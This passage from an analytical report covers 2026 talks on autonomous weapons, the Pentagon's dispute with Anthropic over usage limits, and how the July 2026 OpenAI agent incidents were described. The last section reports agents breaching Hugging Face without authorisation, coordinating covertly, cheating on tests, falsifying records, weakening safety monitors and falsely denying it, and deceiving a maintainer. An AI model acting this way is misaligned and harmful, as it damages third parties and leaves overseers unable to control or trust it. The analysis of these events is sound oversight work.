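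The experts later made some progress on definitions. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) records provisional agreement that the weapons in question can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group's Dutch chair also explored a standard that borrowed from both camps, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the subject of a paper listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The phrase included "control" as a concession to the campaigners, but "context-appropriate" would restore much of the flexibility the United States wanted.

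By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The decision fell to the convention's review conference in Geneva that November. A majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

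In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how delegates gradually cut back the proposal. By Thursday evening they had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday they considered a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed to know what that was. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft no longer promised a treaty but still mentioned prohibitions. Russia reportedly objected to the mention of prohibitions and to the verb "negotiate", and by half past three both were gone from the text.

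The mandates of 2021 and 2023, which the United Nations (2022) and the United Nations (2025) reproduce, show how far the talks have moved:

| Date | Wording | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | Discussion of almost anything, including voluntary guidelines |
| November 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | Drafting parts of a text whose legal status is undecided |
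| November 2026, the majority's proposal | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Bargaining over a treaty |
| November 2026, about 2 a.m. on the last night | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | A text that might not bind anyone but must contain prohibitions |
| November 2026, adopted | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | A complete text, which could consist of voluntary guidelines |

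The experts now have until the end of 2028. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while Løvold calls it a setback. The table partly supports both views. States have moved from possible measures to parts of an instrument to a whole instrument, which is real but slow progress. But they returned to the verb they had used in 2021, and they are no closer to agreeing that the instrument will be binding.

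The dispute over verbs reflected a legal disagreement. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia maintained that existing law governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. One draft therefore called for the protocol mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law and to add rules only "where necessary". If existing law is enough, the commander in the example may launch the drone after a careful legal assessment and not monitor it afterward. Only a new rule would clearly require the commander to keep a working link to the drone.

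States that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and Løvold thinks they now must. This would avoid the veto, but the countries that used it could stay out of the new treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.

### Speed, jamming and responsibility

The usual argument for flexible wording is that some weapons must act faster than people can. A missile that skims the sea at twice the speed of sound and first appears 25 kilometres away will reach a ship in under 40 seconds. If several arrive together, a sailor who had to approve every shot might be too slow to save the ship. This argument is decisive against requiring approval for each shot, but weak against the Red Cross proposal, which would allow a supervised weapon to shoot at missiles over open water.

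Jamming is a harder problem for the Red Cross, because if the drone must stop whenever it loses contact, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the radio link. Defence officials can also argue that a country that gave up such weapons would be less able to deter one that kept them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* raises the possibility that the United States will develop them if its competitors do, and Trump's memorandum accuses rivals of already using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. A treaty could address the concern about deterrence only if those rivals joined it and others could verify their compliance. Verification would be difficult, because supervised and unsupervised drones may differ only in a software setting.

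The reply from the laws of war is that an attacker still has duties after launch. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A commander who has no contact with the drone can't notice either problem. Armies already use weapons they can't recall, such as artillery shells, but a shell lands within minutes of being fired. The drone may search for a target for an hour, so limits on how long and where it can operate matter at least as much as the ability to switch it off.

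It is also hard to hold anyone responsible for what happened to the people on the bus. The commander, the engineers and the officials who approved the drone did not know the bus was there. War-crimes law generally depends on what a person knew or intended, so everyone involved might have a defence.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, uses his own mistake to argue for human responsibility. In Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, he authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy. They fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them, because soldiers have to infer intentions, such as whether a child crouching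 by a road is playing or planting a bomb.

Ramos's story supports the point about responsibility better than the point about judgment. A human with excellent information made the wrong decision, and Ramos concedes that AI might have spotted the contradictions. But afterwards the Army had an officer who answered for the order. Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at sea or at high altitude, where the surroundings are simpler. Although he would rule them out for close combat on the ground, his position is therefore closer than his conclusion suggests to the Pentagon's idea that the right amount of human involvement depends on the setting.

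### The nuclear statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China's agreement was new.

The two leaders did not define "control" or "decision", and they created no way to check compliance. A president might have a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack, and choose from targets that another system recommends. He would still make the decision, although everything he knew came from software and he would be as open to automation bias as anyone else. The Senate's defence bill has a similar gap. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but Liang points out that it would not prohibit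 using AI for nuclear targeting, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban.

Neither government is publicly known to have given AI such a decision, though outsiders would be unlikely to find out. Under a defence law of December 2024, it is still American policy that AI should not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Biden's guidance to national security agencies went further than the Lima statement by prohibiting them from using AI to remove people from steps critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded that guidance, including the rule on informing the president's decision. A replacement may be in the classified annex that the memorandum promised, but the public would not be able to read it.

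## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons bind its own commanders and officials, but they don't settle whether a company that sells AI to the military may rule out some uses of it. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, clashed with Anthropic over this question. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful" purposes. Anthropic accepted nearly all of them but kept two exclusions, and the department responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since ruled on that response under different laws, one against the department and one for it.

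### From a contract clause to a presidential order

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the two sides mostly did not contest. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for this work. By January 2026 the military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while both exclusions were in force.

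In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. Officials told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses", and it gave up most of them but kept those two. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

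Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that Claude was essential.

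At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company, and that no business working with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) pointed out in March that, taken literally, this meant a company using Claude for its customer service chatbot could not be a defence contractor. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February.

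Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, later wrote a four-page memo, dated 2 March, to justify the designation, and Hegseth signed it the next day. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

### Two ideas of control

Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and said that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the military's future. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, made the argument more carefully in the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It argued that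 people who make decisions about war must answer to the President and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

In a court declaration, Michael described one of the officials' fears. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. That would be absurd for a crew with seconds to respond to an attack. But the exception would have loosened the limit, since the department could not otherwise have used Claude for that purpose at all. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in operational decisions.

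Amodei said he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He excluded fully autonomous weapons because, he said, today's models are "simply not reliable enough". He thought such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, and he had offered to help the department make the models more reliable. He objected to surveillance because the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. To the extent that this was legal, he wrote, it was only because the law had not caught up.

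The argument about reliability is familiar from engineering. A company that trains a model knows things about how it fails that a customer may not, just as an engine maker knows the temperature at which its engine breaks. But the department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before they approve it. A commander might also reasonably use an unreliable system if the alternative were losing a ship. Anthropic's knowledge gives it good grounds to warn a customer and to refuse a sale, but does not show that the company's judgment should prevail over that of a customer that has done its own tests.

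The weapons exclusion was also narrower than it sounded. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". An officer who approves a target after twenty seconds is still in the loop, so Anthropic's terms would have allowed people to have very little real control. Those terms did not prevent Claude from helping to identify targets during the strikes on Iran.

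### What "lawful" excludes

A contract for all lawful uses excludes some things, including deliberate attacks on civilians and most wiretapping of Americans without a court order. But government lawyers decide first what is lawful, often in secret, and people who don't know an agency is watching them can't sue. From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a law that let the government obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. A secret court repeatedly approved the programme. The public learned of it in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised it. Officials who asked a supplier for help in 2010 would have said the work was lawful.

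The word "lawful" rules out even less for weapons. The department's own directive permits autonomous weapons, and the department can revise it, so a supplier that agrees to any lawful use also agrees to whatever a later version permits.

Purchased data is the clearest example of the gap Amodei described. Suppose a department office buys location records from a data broker and asks a model to list everyone who attended two protests outside an army base, along with their employers and friends. The office might not need a warrant to buy the records. Its lawyers could object that the project threatened free speech or broke the department's own privacy rules, but they could also approve it, and the people on the list would probably never know. In April 2024 the House voted to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on the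 bill.

Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had publicly denied any intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing humans from targeting decisions, the two uses Anthropic had excluded. If so, the exclusions would have restricted it little at the time, and it was mainly objecting to a supplier's right to set them. Anthropic had reason to want more than an assurance, since a later secretary might have other intentions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the department's proposed compromise contained legal language that would let officials disregard the safeguards "at will".

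### If each supplier sets its own limits

The officials' case is stronger when the supplier is a company other than Anthropic. In 2023 Elon Musk said he had refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his company's Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. People can approve of Amodei's limits and still not want executives to decide which operations an army can carry out. A military that bought from five AI companies might also have to work with five definitions of "surveillance" that voters had no say in.

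A supplier's limits are weaker than this suggests, because the customer can usually switch to another supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. If another company takes on the work that one refuses, the public gets no more protection than the least restrictive supplier offers.

The timing of a supplier's refusal also matters. A company that cuts off its service during a battle takes a decision away from the commander, but if it states its limits before signing, the government is free to buy something else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another provider. On those terms, the company could decide what it sells without taking away the state's authority over what the military does. This solution fails if nobody else can supply what the military needs, or if the government compels the company to sell, as Hegseth threatened to do.

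Some senators wanted Congress to set the limits, as the Senate committee's defence bill and Gillibrand's bill on nuclear targeting would do. Legislation has clear advantages over both sides' proposals because voters choose the people who write it, the department can't revise it alone, and it applies whichever company wins the contract. But Congress is slow, as the history of the bill on purchased data shows, and until it acts, somebody has to decide what the military may do with AI.

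### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026) that it had kept the same two limits as Anthropic and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. But the contract language it quoted begins by allowing the department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reported that critics wondered why the Pentagon would agree to terms it had just rejected from Anthropic. On 2 March, OpenAI announced additional language on surveillance.

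| Subject | What Anthropic sought | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | National security uses, apart from two exclusions | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and established safety protocols | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even where legal | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, "as consistent with" existing legal authorities | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
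| Purchased personal data | Amodei's main example of legal surveillance that worried him | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans with it |
| Intelligence agencies | Lawful foreign intelligence work allowed | Allowed under the laws and directives listed | Agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now, even where legal | No independent direction of them where law or policy requires human control | Unchanged |
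| Other high-stakes decisions | No exclusion at issue | Excluded where law or policy requires a person's approval | Unchanged |
| Supplier's means of enforcement | Contract only; Anthropic could not see or change a deployed model | Cloud deployment, filters that OpenAI runs and updates, and cleared OpenAI staff | Unchanged |
| Later changes in law or policy | Exclusions would still apply | Current standards would still apply, according to OpenAI | Unchanged |

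The contract allowed the department every lawful use, but OpenAI could still say it had kept its limits. Most of the contract's limits refer back to existing law and policy, and OpenAI believed that the law, together with its technical safeguards, already ruled out the uses it objected to. The two descriptions of the contract conflict only when a use is legal but crosses one of OpenAI's limits.

Autonomous weapons may be such a case. The contract bars OpenAI's models from independently directing them wherever law, regulation or policy "requires human control". But the department's directive requires human judgment, not control. If one of OpenAI's models directed the drone that spends an hour searching for rocket launchers, the department could argue that the exclusion didn't apply because nothing required human control.

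OpenAI replies that its models run only in the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Relying on the cloud is an obstacle for a drone whose radio link an enemy can jam, but less of one for a weapon with a secure connection.

OpenAI also says that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change to those rules would not loosen the contract's limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) addressed this claim within days in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*. The published language only partly supports the claim. It cites the January 2023 version of the weapons directive in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to law and policy without a date. The missing date became important in June, when Trump ordered the department to update the directive.

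The March language on surveillance is much stronger. The list of protesters would now break the contract, because the department accepted that the clause prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased data. OpenAI's clause goes further than Anthropic's exclusion because it isn't limited to mass surveillance, but it is weaker in that it covers only what officials do deliberately. A search aimed at foreigners that accidentally collected information about Americans could comply with it. Anthropic had warned the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

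This clause looks like the kind of limit Hegseth had said he would not accept from a supplier. But OpenAI said the department already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. On that view, officials gave up nothing by signing, because the clause only repeated existing law. Amodei thought some of this surveillance was legal, so in his view the same clause would stop the department from doing something the law allowed.

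The Pentagon complained about Anthropic, but OpenAI described having more technical control over its deployed models. OpenAI wrote that it kept "full discretion" over its safety systems, could update the filters that check how the department uses its models, and would keep its own cleared staff involved. Anthropic could do none of this once it had delivered Claude, nor could it read the department's prompts or alter or shut down a deployed model. If officials were mainly afraid that a supplier would interfere during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried them more. They may simply have trusted OpenAI more, but the comparison suggests that they objected more to Anthropic's claim to authority over how Claude was used than to what little technical control it had.

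### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Congress passed the older one after becoming worried in 2010 about attacks through the Pentagon's suppliers. It concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" instead of an adversary and also covers manipulation of a product's design.

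In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that openly refusing a contract term was not the covert sabotage that the older law addresses. The department had changed its explanation during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Later the government argued that the company might "poison" a future update, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. It also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

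Lin accepted only some of Anthropic's arguments. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude, and she said the department remained free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to the military. On 8 April, during the war with Iran, it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of courts managing how the military obtained AI in wartime. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen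 Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

The court upheld the Pentagon's decision two to one on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude to stop it from performing functions the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That wording gives the department considerable authority, because it can treat the possibility that a supplier will hold it to the supplier's own reading of a contract as a security risk.

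The two statutes' wording probably explains part of the difference between the rulings, because it is easier to show that a supplier is "any person" than that it is an adversary. But the judges also disagreed about the evidence and about how far to trust the department's predictions, so the wording may not have been decisive. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the Washington court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

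On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are limited evidence. The request was still pending in late November.

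For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban, so civilian agencies can still use Claude, and defence contractors can use it in work for other customers.

### What changed and what did not

Neither court had to rule on Hegseth's January instruction to demand "any lawful use", which remains the department's stated policy. The Washington ruling strengthens that policy, because a supplier that insists on a limit now risks exclusion as well as losing a contract. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk.

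OpenAI accepted the general clause and still obtained some specific limits, and it asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. It strengthened those limits after a backlash in which, according to Built In, the rate of ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 per cent. The timing suggests that public pressure helped, but OpenAI said only that it wanted to make its principles clearer. Anthropic kept its two exclusions, although it feared it could lose as much as several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if the full ban took effect.

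The government continued to deal with Anthropic. In April senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss Mythos, a new model Anthropic was deploying for cyber defence. According to press reports cited in Lin's ruling, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it. A separate dispute followed in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks.

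Congress has changed less than the department or the companies. The Senate committee approved a bill that responds partly to the pressure on Anthropic, but that did not make it law. Neither court had to decide whether the government may buy Americans' personal data and analyse it with AI, the practice Amodei had given as his reason for not trusting the word "lawful".

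## What the 2026 OpenAI agent incidents were called

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers although nobody had asked them to. Within weeks, people had called the break-in a security incident, a warning shot, a loss of control and a case of AI going rogue. Each description places the blame differently, and authorities in California, Australia and the EU have since had to decide how to respond.

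### What happened

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. On 8 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, and by 11 July hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets.

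METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the automated scorer, whereas OpenAI had first said they were after the test's answers. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got those answers. It made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

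Some agents refused to join the attack and wrote that it was clearly unethical. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another agent that paused because Hugging Face was outside its task, then continued after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their own work. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

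METR's staff worked at OpenAI for six days without payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's own handling of the incident. Their report is therefore good evidence about the agents but not much help in judging whether managers acted responsibly. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted the kind of access that American transport accident investigators get. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also called for deeper inquiries, which could take weeks or months.

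Other cases emerged in the following months. In May, OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks, according to *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Information Age reported that the government did not learn of the breach until September. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and said that one of the agents had then falsely denied doing so.

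After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Britain's AI Security Institute also reported that an agent it was testing had invented human identities to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code.

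### Who used which words

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described its models as "hyperfocused" on the test. It did not use the word "rogue". The Associated Press report on ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), attributed the word to OpenAI, as did Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Fatimah's article also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that the company had had "a significant security incident".

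By the end of August OpenAI was using graver language, calling the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world and saying its models were approaching capabilities that "could allow for real loss of control". Campaigners also used the phrase "warning shot", in the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) and 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave her personal view that this might be the last warning anyone gets.

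Calling the incidents a "warning shot" draws attention to what might happen next rather than to the damage already done. That suits campaigners, who want governments to act before a disaster, but it also helps OpenAI by making its failure sound like a useful discovery. Some OpenAI staff had already noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, although the phrase suggests that nobody had been warned before.

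Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that the agents "escaped" OpenAI's control. The word is only partly accurate because the agents got out of the test environment but the models kept running on OpenAI's computers, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out. The foundation still calls the case an early example of AI that has "gone rogue". According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Samuel Hammond reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has left its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that definition, the July agents were misbehaving but not rogue.

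The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more cautious. Its paper *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* presents the attack as a warning of "one possible route" to loss of control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe case was.

Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from a security company, put the problem in OpenAI's management. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, went further and criticised the panel for examining the model more closely than the company. Each of these descriptions, taken alone, suggests a different response:

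| Description | Cause it suggests | Who seems responsible | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, July) | New hacking ability and a narrow goal | Nobody in particular | Better containment and defences |
| "Warning shot" (OpenAI, August, and campaigners) | Capabilities outrunning safeguards | The whole industry | Action before a worse incident |
| "Rogue" (press reports) | The machine's disobedience | The machine | Confining it or switching it off |
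| "Escape" (press reports) | Weak confinement | Whoever built the test environment | Stronger isolation |
| "Benign" over-persistence (OpenAI, October) | An agent trying too hard to finish | Those who trained it, though only for a mistake | Training agents to stop |
| "Governance failure" (Recorded Future) | Missing or unused controls | Managers | Clear rules and authority to intervene |
| Misalignment (UN panel) | Training that produces unwanted goals | Developers | Several layers of safeguards |
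| "Corporate (mis)behavior" (Tucker and colleagues) | Poor engineering and bad incentives | The company | Legal liability |

According to ABC News, OpenAI said "benign" over-persistence might explain the two monitoring cases in October, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Persistence plausibly played a part in what happened in July, because the agents kept working on tasks they could not solve. It explains less about why an agent would falsely deny having weakened a monitor. Whatever the explanation, weaker monitoring makes it harder for people to notice the next problem.

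### The machine or the company

"Rogue" attracted the most objections. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other issues. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said of the agent, "It's not gone rogue" (Stokel-Walker, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In his view, OpenAI gave the agent a job and it cheated to get it done.

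Tucker and colleagues make the fullest version of this argument. They say that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They think talk of a model out of control shifts blame away from the company and advertises the model's power. In their view, it also encourages officials to look for technical fixes when they could hold the company liable without settling whether AI might one day cause human extinction.

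OpenAI's account supports much of this. The company ran the test without its usual protections or its monitors for dangerous reasoning. It later found that its ChatGPT setup could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The people who handled a related outage in early July restarted the evaluations because they did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. This was a failure of institutional control, since OpenAI could stop the agents but the people with the authority to do so lacked the information.

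Some of OpenAI's remedies address that failure. It has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who may approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Calling the agents "rogue" would not explain why such rules are needed.

The opposite mistake is to treat the attack as an ordinary security failure. Recorded Future observes that human hackers already used most of the agents' techniques, but that the agents came to use them in an unfamiliar way. Agents that OpenAI was testing carried out the attack in large groups, without being instructed to. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during training, which had reinforced some of the cheating.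 A stronger test environment might contain that tendency but would not remove it. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) adds that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do.

Tucker and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they say that the system did exactly what OpenAI built it to do. OpenAI built the test to keep the agents separate, and some agents' reasoning described Hugging Face as outside the task. Tucker and colleagues reply that such text is only plausible output and does not show that an agent had intentions. That is a good reason to avoid words like "lying" and "sacrifice". But even if the text doesn't show intentions, OpenAI's monitors could have used it to predict the attack.

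The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a company chooses how to train its models and so can be responsible for misalignment as well as for a badly isolated test. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote, in a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, that the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), also says the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". The panel worries more about how developers now train agents, because an agent may come out of training with goals nobody gave it, break safety rules it has recognised and hide what it has done.

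### Whether it was a loss of control

Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers considered this the first real-world loss-of-control scenario. Whether it qualifies depends on which official definition is used. In addition to the definitions in the laws and reports discussed earlier, the UN panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* applies the term only when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an AI, with unintended and "potentially catastrophic" consequences.

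| Definition | Does the July attack meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Yes | The agents went beyond their intended scope, which is enough |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | People regained control, and doing so was not extremely costly |
| SB 53, loss of control | No | Nobody is known to have been hurt |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | No, judging by the actual damage | The known harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
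| SB 53, deceptive model | Unclear | The agents falsified records, but the effect on catastrophic risk is disputable |
| EU Code of Practice | Unclear | People failed to direct the agents but could shut them down; the effect on the EU market is also uncertain |
| UN panel | Unclear | People failed to direct or constrain the agents but did stop them |
| RAND | Unclear | Oversight failed, but "potentially catastrophic" is a matter of judgement |

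Whether the July attack meets the EU and UN definitions depends on how one reads "or". In ordinary English, someone who cannot direct, constrain or stop a system can do none of the three. On that reading, the attack falls outside both definitions, because OpenAI shut the agents down. If failing at any one of the three is enough, the attack meets the UN definition and the first part of the EU one. Neither definition clearly covers the agents' most troubling advantage, which was that nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack for several days.

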